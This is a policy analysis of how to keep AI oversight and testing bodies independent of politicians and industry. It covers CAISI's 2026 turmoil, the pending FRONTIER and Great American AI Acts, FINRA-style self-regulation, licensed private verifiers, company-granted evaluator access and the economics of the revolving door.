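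The Federal Reserve is another exception, but an AI agency could not easily use it. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day, the Court sided with a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrow ruling that the administration had failed to let her argue her case. The bank's tradition goes back to the national banks of the early republic, and AI regulation has no comparable history.

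It is unsettled whether Congress can still protect more junior officials from dismissal. Older cases allowed it to restrict the dismissal of some "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as a department head. The Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have put those cases in doubt. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority had made no exception for civil service protections, although other precedents still support them. The people who run a testing body's tests are mostly ordinary civil servants. If they lost their protection, a politician could bypass the head of the body and dismiss the author of a report.

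Congress can also require the Senate to confirm the head, set a quorum, or require more than a simple majority for decisions. On a board with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a rule requiring four votes would give the minority a veto. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act. They are also weaker after *Slaughter*, because a president who can dismiss the minority members can leave the board with too few members to make decisions.

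### CAISSI in 2026

CAISI had none of these protections in April 2026, when the Commerce Department dismissed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days and appointed Chris Fall in his place. At around that time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to a report that Reuters relayed in October. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

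Mahasenan (2026), in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*, reported on 10 June that the White House had told the centre, on national security grounds, to stop releasing its evaluations of advanced models. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) shows that a Republican objected as well as Democrats. Budd, who represents North Carolina, addressed his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied in Lutnick, which suggests he thought the decision was theirs. Budd (2026) argued that publishing more of the centre's research would help American developers of models and benchmarks.

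Fall resigned about three months after his appointment. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* reported that Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, would also act as head of the centre. A Commerce official said Fall's post had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick for an explanation. Khanna (2026) complained about the lack of stable leadership and said the centre had recently stopped publishing what it found about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

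The halt in publication seems to have been partial, although press accounts described a complete stop. NIST lists entries on two Chinese models released in June and August, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and guidance on preparing for incidents that appeared under the centre's newest name. Developers had published the weights of both models, so these entries don't show that the centre was free to report on unreleased American models. It could have kept publishing while withholding the results that matter most to American companies.

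The White House became more closely involved in AI oversight in the autumn. On 4 October, Trump met the leaders of the largest AI companies and then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). That month he also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar". On 12 October, Reuters relayed the report about CAISSI, which said that three unnamed senior officials would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

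An Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November described a looser arrangement. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that people at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it promised "continued U.S. leadership" and said that Trump had commissioned his science advisers to report on the risks.

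Some people think the centre could gain from this. A tester who briefs the president's staff before a launch may have more influence than one who publishes a report afterwards, and a small office with a powerful patron may find it easier to get money. The money hadn't arrived by November, although seven months is a short time in federal budgeting. The White House's complaint about coordination could also be sincere.

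Nobody has published evidence that the White House changed a finding, but the informality is still a problem, even by the standard Roberts set in *Slaughter*. If the Commerce Secretary is formally responsible for the centre while someone in the White House decides what it publishes, voters and members of Congress can't easily tell whom to blame.

### What the 2026 bills would change

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, would write the centre into law. It would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish the centre and another three months to appoint a director. The *FRONTIER Act*, which Obernolte drafted in July, would go further and create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with power to make binding rules.

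| | CAISSI in November 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | Statute | Statute |
| Head | NIST's director, acting | Director whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | Under Secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints |
| Term or removal protection | None | None in the appointing clause | None in the appointing clause |
| Main powers | Tests by agreement | Evaluations and voluntary guidelines | Binding rules, and licences for private assessors |

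The Great American AI Act draft would have prevented little of what happened in 2026. Under the draft, a future Commerce Secretary could not abolish the centre by memo, but could still dismiss a director after four days. The draft requires the centre to publish cybersecurity tools and guidelines, but its clause on evaluating AI systems doesn't require anyone to publish the results. It would also authorise $100 million for the centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

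The *FRONTIER Act* relies more on procedure. The Under Secretary would have to give public notice of most proposed rules and invite comments, so a politically convenient change would at least be visible. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would review which companies and models the law covers, then publish and explain the decision. However, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. Political pressure could therefore lead the Under Secretary to release companies from the rules, but bringing smaller ones in would take a new law.

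Both texts let the Commerce Secretary make the appointment alone, although the Constitution would allow Congress to require Senate confirmation. Skipping confirmation makes the post quicker to fill, which has some appeal after a year of vacancies, but it gives up one of the few checks that *Slaughter* clearly left in place.

Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. Transformer reported that the Great American AI Act's sponsors had not introduced it, and that its plan to override state laws had "all but killed" its chances in this Congress. The sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately, and the House science committee's smaller bill would at least establish the centre in law. The *FRONTIER Act* will lapse with every other unfinished bill when this Congress ends in January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

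In September 2026, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. After *Slaughter*, members of such a board could expect protection from removal only if the board exercised no executive power, for instance if it investigated accidents and made recommendations but issued no orders. The National Transportation Safety Board works roughly like this for plane crashes, while other agencies make the rules. A statute protects its members from removal, but the courts have not yet settled whether that protection survives.

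## Independence from industry: funding, access and seats on the board

Even if ministers cannot silence an AI oversight body, it may still depend on the companies it tests. They may fund it, control its access to their models, or have representatives who vote on its standards for passing a test. A restaurant inspectorate would have the same problem if restaurants funded it, decided when it could enter their kitchens and voted on the hygiene code.

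Industry money does the most harm when the payer can withhold it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is funded by fees from the firms it regulates, but those firms must pay whether or not they like its decisions. If five frontier labs instead each volunteered a fifth of a testing body's $200 million budget, a lab that disliked a report could withdraw its $40 million, and the staff would know this before they wrote the report.

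An oversight body that takes no money from companies can still depend on them for access. AISI is government-funded, but it can examine unreleased models only because the labs let it.

### How FINRA works

Since July 2026, much of the American debate has been about whether AI needs its own version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. FINRA is a *self-regulatory organisation*, a body that an industry funds and partly runs and that makes and enforces rules for that industry, usually under a public regulator. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the financial markets, supervises FINRA.

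Brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join FINRA, which can then examine them, demand their records and fine them. A firm that objects can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, though it rarely does, according to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026).

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. Their majority is thin. If one of them voted with the whole industry side, the board would split 11 to 11, and if two did, the industry would win. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report a worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

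FINRA's members must fund it and give it access, and they sit on its board without holding a majority. A comparable body for AI would need all of these features, but the proposals so far include only some of them.

### The proposals of July 2026

The proposals followed two improvised interventions by the US government. In June 2026 it put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which led the company to disable them temporarily. OpenAI significantly changed one of its models before release at the government's request. Both companies called the demands excessive.

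In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would probably provide most of its funding. Labs would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the testing had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

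The body Hassabis proposes would choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models. It would develop its first tests in consultation with the labs and later write its own, which the labs would not see in advance. This order is understandable because the labs know the most about testing, but it means they would help write the first tests of their own models. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the testing had been shown to work, and until someone did, a lab could withhold a model.

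The administration was working on a similar idea. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop. It would create an independent AI regulator that reported to the SEC and give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan in July. The report left open how the regulator would be funded, which tests it would run and what the SEC would do.

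According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, instead preferred a federal agency closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block the release of AI models.

The best argument for a self-regulatory organisation is that it could use industry money to hire good AI engineers. Thomas puts their pay at roughly $1 million a year, which Congress does not let agencies pay civil servants. CAISI's whole budget for the 2026 fiscal year would cover ten such engineers, with nothing left for computers. The president also could not dismiss the organisation's board, which matters more since the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*.

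That protection is limited because courts don't allow a private body's rules to bind companies until a government agency has approved them, and the president can dismiss the agency's head. The president could therefore block the board's rules even without the power to remove the board.

Thomas proposes charging the companies that sell computing power to reduce the labs' influence over the budget. Statute would set upper and lower limits on the rate. The largest sellers include Google and Microsoft, which also build AI models, so the money would still come from the industry. But no company could withdraw it after a bad report, which is the more important protection.

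His method of choosing independent governors is less convincing. Each candidate would need the support of a majority of both the industry governors and the sitting independents. This would keep out people whom the industry considers ignorant or hostile, but it would also give the industry a veto over the people meant to outvote it. A candidate who had written harshly about frontier labs might never get a seat.

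Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. This objection is weaker against FINRA, which the SEC supervises, than against a body whose supervisor has no AI expertise. The SEC has supervised such organisations for decades, but it has little ability to judge the quality of a test for biological risk.

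Neither plan had produced a new body by early December. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the watchdog to be operating "before year-end". A draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation circulated within the administration, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that work on it had stalled.

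Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its terms, and *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the audits are to be independent. Trump said there should be "tremendous self-regulation". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, but *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) found it unclear how anyone would enforce the accord. The accord is very different from FINRA because companies choose whether to sign.

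### The comparison with credit-rating agencies

Companies that sell bonds pay agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate those bonds. Nguyen and colleagues call this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators, and say it damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

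The payments may not have caused the bad ratings, since the agencies also used poor models of the housing market. Better evidence comes from 1974, when S&P switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging bond issuers, as Moody's already did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the change and no different after it. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. This is fairly good evidence that the source of payment affected the ratings.

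The comparison with credit rating agencies fits some AI proposals better than others. A bond issuer can switch to another agency if it expects a more favorable rating there, but a lab under a single compulsory standards body could not. A FINRA-style body would therefore avoid the most damaging feature of the ratings market. But if it became lax, there would be no competitor whose stricter results would show this.

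Where evaluators compete, conflicts of interest could be worse in AI than in bond rating. A rating agency has thousands of customers and can easily survive losing one, but an AI evaluator with three customers might lose a third of its income if it offended one of them. Bonds also default often enough for investors to learn which ratings were wrong. A catastrophe from an AI model would be rare if it happened at all, so an evaluator could be too generous for years without anyone finding out.

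### Separating the money and tying it to access

Vinh Nguyen and colleagues accept that a FINRA-style body could be reasonable. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and his co-author Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so both know the government side well. To address the ratings problem, the group proposes dividing the work into parts and controlling which parts industry can pay for.

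Companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks, but not for the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would do the evaluations. For example, RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, could be paired with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit.

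This division makes sense because a company that helps pay for a computer cluster gains little influence over the pass mark. It might gain some, since testers tend to measure what their tools measure well. If the shared tools were excellent at detecting hacking ability but poor at detecting deception, the results would probably reflect that. Still, this influence is weaker than a vote on the standard.

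The proposal is vaguer about who would pay the evaluators. Credit rating agencies went wrong on this point, because they were paid by the issuers whose securities they rated. The proposal also needs "neutral, non-industry money" for the specifications, and Congress has provided little funding. Private donors could help, but some of the richest people interested in AI safety made their money in technology, so their donations may not be neutral.

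The proposal would also put money and access into the same agreement. A company would commit for several years to pay and to provide its models, including those it uses only internally. Companies now grant access one release at a time, under a non-disclosure agreement, so a company that dislikes a report can quietly withhold its next model. Under the proposal, it would have to break a contract to do that, and other people would notice. A contract can't do everything a law can, because a company might prefer a lawsuit to a damaging test result, but it could be in place long before Congress passed anything.

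Guaranteed access also creates a security problem that FINRA never had. A body with early access to every lab's models would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and some of its findings would be secret. Nguyen and colleagues want to decide in advance which results are public, which go only to the lab and which are classified. Otherwise officials could classify results merely because they are embarrassing.

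### Private verifiers with a government licence

Governments could also license private organisations to do the testing. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue for this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) because they think governments can't keep up with AI by writing detailed rules themselves. Governments would set the outcomes they wanted, such as a maximum level of some risk, and companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. These regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching those outcomes.

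Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary system of private certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). As an incentive to join, developers that earned a certificate would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* is closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. It would create *independent verification organisations*, private bodies licensed by the government to assess AI developers. Developers would have to hire one if, over the previous three years, they had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety measures were adequate, including for models it used only internally.

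The bill's Under Secretary would issue the licences. An applicant would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, report where its money came from and audit its own staff and leaders for ties to AI companies. It would also have to submit a plan that set out its tests and its staff's qualifications. It would lose the licence if:

- a material change compromised its independence
- its plan turned out to be misleading, or it departed from the plan in a way that impaired its work
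- new technology made its methods obsolete
- the models it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had not followed its advice

The last condition gives a verifier a strong reason to report problems, because a warning on file could save its licence. Verifiers might even warn too often, just as doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary scans.

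The bill doesn't define independence from the AI industry, and the term will be hard to apply. A verifier with no shares in any lab and no former lab employees might still get all its income from four labs. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether that verifier counts as independent, and if it doesn't, no verifier could do the job for long.

The main objection to private verifiers is that they compete for clients, and because the bill lets developers choose their verifier, a strict one might lose business to a lenient one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group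 of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. A chimney is also much easier to recheck than an AI company's safety measures. Even so, the experiment suggests that private auditing can work if the client doesn't choose the auditor. Congress could have the government assign verifiers and pay them from a common fund.

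The *FRONTIER Act* includes the rechecks but not the assignment or the fund. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer would have no official chance to request changes before the government saw the report.

The bill itself sets stricter conflict-of-interest rules for auditors than for the licensed verifiers, which is odd because the verifiers' judgements matter more. It also requires annual audits of whether developers follow their own published safety frameworks, and it forbids payment that depends on the result and any financial interest between auditor and developer. For verifiers, it leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. These could include the same bans, but an Under Secretary friendlier to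 industry could leave them out.

The bill would also shield verifiers from almost all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without the shield, perhaps no insurer would cover a verifier, since one disaster could bankrupt it. But the shield removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful, so the threat of losing the licence matters more. The bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on how independent the verifiers were in practice.

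### Company experts on the AI Risk Board

The *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, proposed by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST that includes company experts. Five senior officials, including the heads of NIST and the National Security Agency, would each select one or more members. The Commerce Secretary would add experts from outside government, who must include some people with ties to AI developers and some without.

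Members would have to publicly disclose their relevant financial and employment relationships. They could not take part in discussions or votes from which they or their employer would "directly and materially benefit". A member who broke the conflict-of-interest policy would lose their seat.

The word "directly" makes the recusal rule hard to apply. The board's main task would be to work out which capabilities make a model a serious risk. Suppose a member from OpenAI votes for a definition that happens to exclude OpenAI's next model, along with several of its competitors' models. The company benefits, but it could argue that the benefit is indirect because it comes from a general standard. The rule would rarely apply on that reading, while a stricter one would require company experts to leave the room for the discussions in which their knowledge was most useful.

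The board could reduce the problem by letting company experts answer questions but not vote. The bill doesn't require this or limit how many members may come from companies. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry ones, a simple protection that Warner's board lacks. The officials' appointees might well form a majority anyway, but this would depend on how many people each official and the Commerce Secretary chose.

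### Who sets the thresholds under the 2026 executive order

Under the executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models undergo testing. Developers have no formal vote, but unlike the public, they have had an opportunity to influence the system.

On 4 August several companies met officials at the White House to review the draft framework for testing. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. The companies at the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to this arrangement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy, with good reason, because a threshold for testing can favour large companies by imposing costs on a smaller competitor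 or by exempting a model that one of them is about to release.

In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the companies changed a threshold or only read it. Officials have good reasons to consult companies on a technical standard, and some details of the tests should stay secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. But these reasons do not explain why the rule for which models need testing must also be secret.

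### Access by consent

A body without regulatory powers gets some access and information through cooperation that a regulator might not. Anthropic let AISI test Mythos although no law required it to. A lab's engineers can also explain a failed safeguard to a tester who cannot fine the company, while a regulator might get its explanation from the company's lawyers. The tester can then help fix the weakness before release, which is often more useful than punishing the company later.

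The drawbacks are harder to see. Testers may be tempted to soften a report, and they may never hear about a model that the company chose not to show them. Writing franker reports would not solve the second problem.

Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI, and the EU AI Office's powers are too new for comparison. The balance probably depends on how much a bad result harms the company. If the worst outcome is an awkward report and some extra work, most labs will cooperate, and a small testing body learns more than it loses. If a failed test can keep a model off the American market, as in the later stage of Hassabis's plan, a lab has a strong reason to show as little as it can. A testing body should therefore get a legal right of access before it gets the power to block a release, or at least at the same time.

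Warner's bill would separate access to AI models from the power to require changes to them. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency each frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, but the agency could offer only voluntary security advice. The minimum fine for ignoring the rule would be $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. A large lab could afford that, so the deterrent would depend largely on how far above the minimum the courts went.

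Companies have begun to offer private evaluators much more access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covered METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The companies' terms differ from each other and from what the *FRONTIER Act* would require.

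| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for four assessors | Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within an agreed scope | Unredacted records, staff and systems, by law |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays | Developer must publish the report within 30 days |
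| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can remove confidential information | Only for listed reasons, and the government can review them |

Anthropic's terms for METR look somewhat stronger, because "confidential information" can cover almost anything a company hasn't announced, and a delay can make a report irrelevant if the model is already on sale. But Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, and OpenAI has made its offer to more organisations.

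Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits what they can see, but METR's position is less secure because it is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners. METR also has to consider its access to other companies, since a company deciding whether to admit outside evaluators will look at how they treated the last company that did.

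Government testers could use these terms as a minimum in their own negotiations. A lab that lets a nonprofit publish without a veto would find it awkward to demand a veto over AISI's reports. Testers could also borrow a rule from the *FRONTIER Act*, under which the public version of a report must describe and justify each redaction. Readers would then know, for example, that a company had removed four pages on hacking, and could question the decision.

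## Why a future job in industry might bias an official, and why it might not

A frontier lab may offer an oversight body's testers their next job, even if it doesn't fund the body or have a seat on its board. Suppose a tester at AISI has to decide how long to keep attacking a new model before she calls its safeguards adequate. If she hopes to work for the company that built it, she might stop early to please her future colleagues. She might also keep going, because breaking the model would show them her skill.

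Economists have theories for both possibilities. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026) complain in *Leave the Door Open?* that the debate is still largely binary. Critics say the revolving door leads to capture, while defenders such as the law professor David Zaring think we should learn to live with it.

### The argument that future jobs make officials lenient

The usual argument has four premises:

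1. Officials expect, or at least hope, to work later for the companies they oversee.
2. Those companies prefer to hire officials who were lenient towards them.
3. Officials know this and become more lenient.
4. The public is worse off as a result.

The argument is only about how officials behave in office. A former official who lobbies her old colleagues creates a separate problem, even if she was strict until her last day.

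One objection is that many officials don't want to work in industry. Some of AISI's staff, for example, gave up much higher pay to work there. But they may not plan to stay in government, and few employers besides the labs and governments need someone who can test a frontier model. An official who only wants to keep the option open can also be influenced, even if she hasn't applied for a job. Enough AI officials probably want an industry job, or the option of one, for it to matter.

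Companies may not prefer to hire lenient officials. Once a model is on sale, the company gains nothing directly by rewarding the tester who passed it. The company needs employees who can find flaws before its customers do, and a tester who missed flaws looks like a poor candidate.

Even an official who expects a reward may not act on it. She may take pride in her work or fear getting caught, and her colleagues may rerun her tests. The journalist Steven Pearlstein, whom Eckstein and colleagues cite as a defender of the revolving door, doubts that such exchanges of favours are a serious problem. But they do happen. Darleen Druyun, a senior procurement official in the US Air Force, went to prison for nine months after approving a Boeing contract at inflated prices to improve her chances of a job there. A tester could be much subtler, for example by trying 2,000 automated prompts instead of 20,000,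 or by calling a risk "limited" when the evidence justified "serious".

Finally, leniency may not harm the public on balance. An official might be relaxing a rule that was too strict. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) also mentions two benefits of the revolving door. Former officials take useful expertise to the companies, and officials may accept lower government salaries if they expect better pay later. This objection is weaker for AI testing if the harm from one missed danger could outweigh years of savings on salaries.

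### How a company can reward leniency without a deal

Brezis and Weiss (1997) describe a well-paid job after government as an implicit bribe. A company will try to capture an official if it gains more from lax regulation than capturing the official costs. If a month's delay to a launch would cost a lab £50 million, promising an official an extra £1 million in salary to avoid it is cheap. But no court will enforce such a promise, so the official can't be sure the company will keep it.

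De Chiara and Schwarz explain why it might. Their model has one company that lives forever and a series of officials who each serve for one period. In every period the company wants approval for a new product worth *G* to it. The product is unsafe with probability *q*, in which case it does damage *D*. They assume that

*D* > *G* > *qD*.

A product might be worth £100 million and have a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, in which case it would do £400 million of damage. An unsafe product does more harm than good, but the expected damage is only £40 million, so a government that has no evidence about whether the product is safe should approve it. The official looks for evidence of danger. If she finds some and hides it, the government approves the product and the company gains £100 million.

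If the company dealt with the government only once, it would have no reason to reward the official after the approval, and she would have no reason to trust it. A company that expects to need many more approvals has a reason to keep its word, because the next official can see whether this one got the promised job. It will give a reward *R* as long as *R* is smaller than the value of the future leniency it would lose by breaking its word.

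An official can learn the pattern without discussing it with anyone, by watching where her predecessors went to work, so there may be no secret meeting for a whistleblower to report. A company can hire a former official openly and say, perhaps truthfully, that it wanted her skills. It can't send the same message with a bribe, because it has to keep the bribe secret.

This theory fits frontier labs in one respect, since a few companies keep bringing new models to the same testers. But it also requires the company to value its future reputation. A lab that expects the race for advanced AI to be over in two years has little reason to maintain a good reputation among the testers of 2030. Later officials must also know both who was lenient and who was hired. If labs hire strict and lenient testers alike, later officials won't learn from those hires that leniency helps them get a job.

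### Why companies might pay for skill instead

The rival theory is that companies hire former officials for what they know. In *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, Che (1995) uses this theory to argue that a government can gain from the revolving door, and sometimes even from tolerating collusion.

An official who knows more about the AI industry is better at catching violations and could earn a higher wage at a company. If she could never work in industry, she might earn the same government salary whether or not she studied how labs train their models. If she can, studying this raises her future wage, and the government gets better testing without paying her more. This works only if the same knowledge is valuable in both jobs. Knowing which civil servant to call, for example, might raise her industry wage without helping her catch violations.

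She also has a reason to show what she knows. A company can't observe *s* directly, but it can look at her record, and an official who understands the industry will find hidden violations more easily. Che argues that she may therefore regulate more aggressively to signal her qualifications. The theory fits AI testing well, because labs employ their own teams to attack models, and breaking a well-defended model is good evidence that she could do that job. But she might also present a trivial weakness as a serious one to get noticed.

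Che argues that the hope of colluding with a company may make an official look harder for violations, because she can sell her silence only if she has found one. Suppose that an official with no such hope finds 50 per cent of violations and reports them all, while an official who hopes for a deal finds 80 per cent but hides 30 per cent of those in return for favours. The government is better off with the corrupt official, because it learns of 56 per cent of all violations (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56) instead of 50 per cent.

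The advantage disappears once deals succeed more than 37.5 per cent of the time. De Chiara and Schwarz's theory suggests they could succeed often, since a company and an official can collude without discussing it. Counting violations is also misleading if some are far worse than others, because a lab would pay most to hide its worst result, the one the public most needs to know about.

Officials could also make themselves more valuable by making the rules hard to follow. In a later paper, Brezis describes a market for "bureaucratic capital", roughly an official's knowledge of the rules and of the people who apply them. Brezis argues that the revolving door leads officials to create too much of this capital, which slows economic growth. The political elite, on this account, still finds it worthwhile to allow it. An official overseeing AI might write a 400-page testing standard full of judgement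 calls, then leave to advise labs on how to pass. She would have been strict throughout, but a shorter standard might have protected the public just as well.

### Salant's case for friendly regulators

Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, studies public utilities, where a regulator can harm the public by being too hard on a company. As with the broken promises Gilardi described, the regulator can wait until an electricity company has built a power station and then please voters by cutting the price the company may charge.

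If a regulator and a company deal with each other year after year, the regulator may keep prices fair so that the company keeps investing. But if the regulator and the company's manager both leave in the same year, the regulator has nothing to lose by cutting the price that year, so the manager doesn't invest. Both can foresee this the year before, when the regulator again has no future investment to protect, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Salant finds that investment incentives are minimal when the two sides have finite terms that end together.

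Staggered terms help because one side will always be around later to reward or punish the other. The revolving door can help in a similar way. Let *g* be what the regulator would gain by cutting the price in her last year, and *J* the value to her of a job at the company if she keeps the price fair. If *J* is greater than *g*, she keeps the price fair, the company builds the power station, and its customers get electricity.

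The company in this story rewards a regulator for treating it well, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model. The results differ because a fair price benefits the public, while hidden evidence harms it. AI testing looks more like the case of hidden evidence, since frontier labs don't need encouragement from testers to invest. But labs do take a risk when they show testers an unreleased model. An official who hopes to work in the industry may be more careful with its secrets, and labs may then share more with her.

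### An example with numbers

Suppose a job at a frontier lab is worth £1,000,000 more to a tester than staying in government, counted over her whole time there. If she tests as usual, she has a 30 per cent chance of an offer, and that chance has an expected value of £300,000. If leniency would raise the chance to 35 per cent, the expected value would rise to £350,000, a gain of £50,000.

If rigour would instead raise her chance from 30 to 35 per cent, and leniency would leave it unchanged, she has the same £50,000 incentive to be rigorous. If her conduct does not affect her chance, the £1,000,000 gives her no incentive either way. A large gap between public and private pay therefore shows how strong the incentive could be, but not whether it favours rigour or leniency.

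Leniency may also carry a risk. If it created a 2 per cent chance of a scandal that cost her £2.5 million in career earnings, the expected loss would be £50,000, which would cancel the gain. A tester who hopes to work for one lab has no reason to be lenient towards its competitors, and may even help her future employer by being hard on them.

Suppose the government bans her from working for any lab for a year after she leaves, without paying her. If the year costs her £300,000, the job is worth only £700,000 more than staying, and a five-percentage-point better chance of getting it is worth £35,000 instead of £50,000. The ban weakens her incentive by 30 per cent whether labs reward leniency or rigour, but it doesn't change which of the two they reward.

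A lab could also undo the ban's effect by offering a £300,000 joining bonus. The ban might still reduce her chance of an offer if her knowledge of government or of the latest models went out of date while she waited, and that would be harder for the lab to offset. Paying her £300,000 more to stay would reduce the incentive just as much as the ban, without leaving her unemployed for a year.

De Chiara and Schwarz prefer a ban that depends on what the official reported. An official could join the company only if she had provided evidence of danger. In the example, the official would then lose her chance of the lab job by being lenient and keep it by being rigorous. They find that a conditional ban is usually more efficient than a blanket ban. The length of a cooling-off period could also depend on the report.

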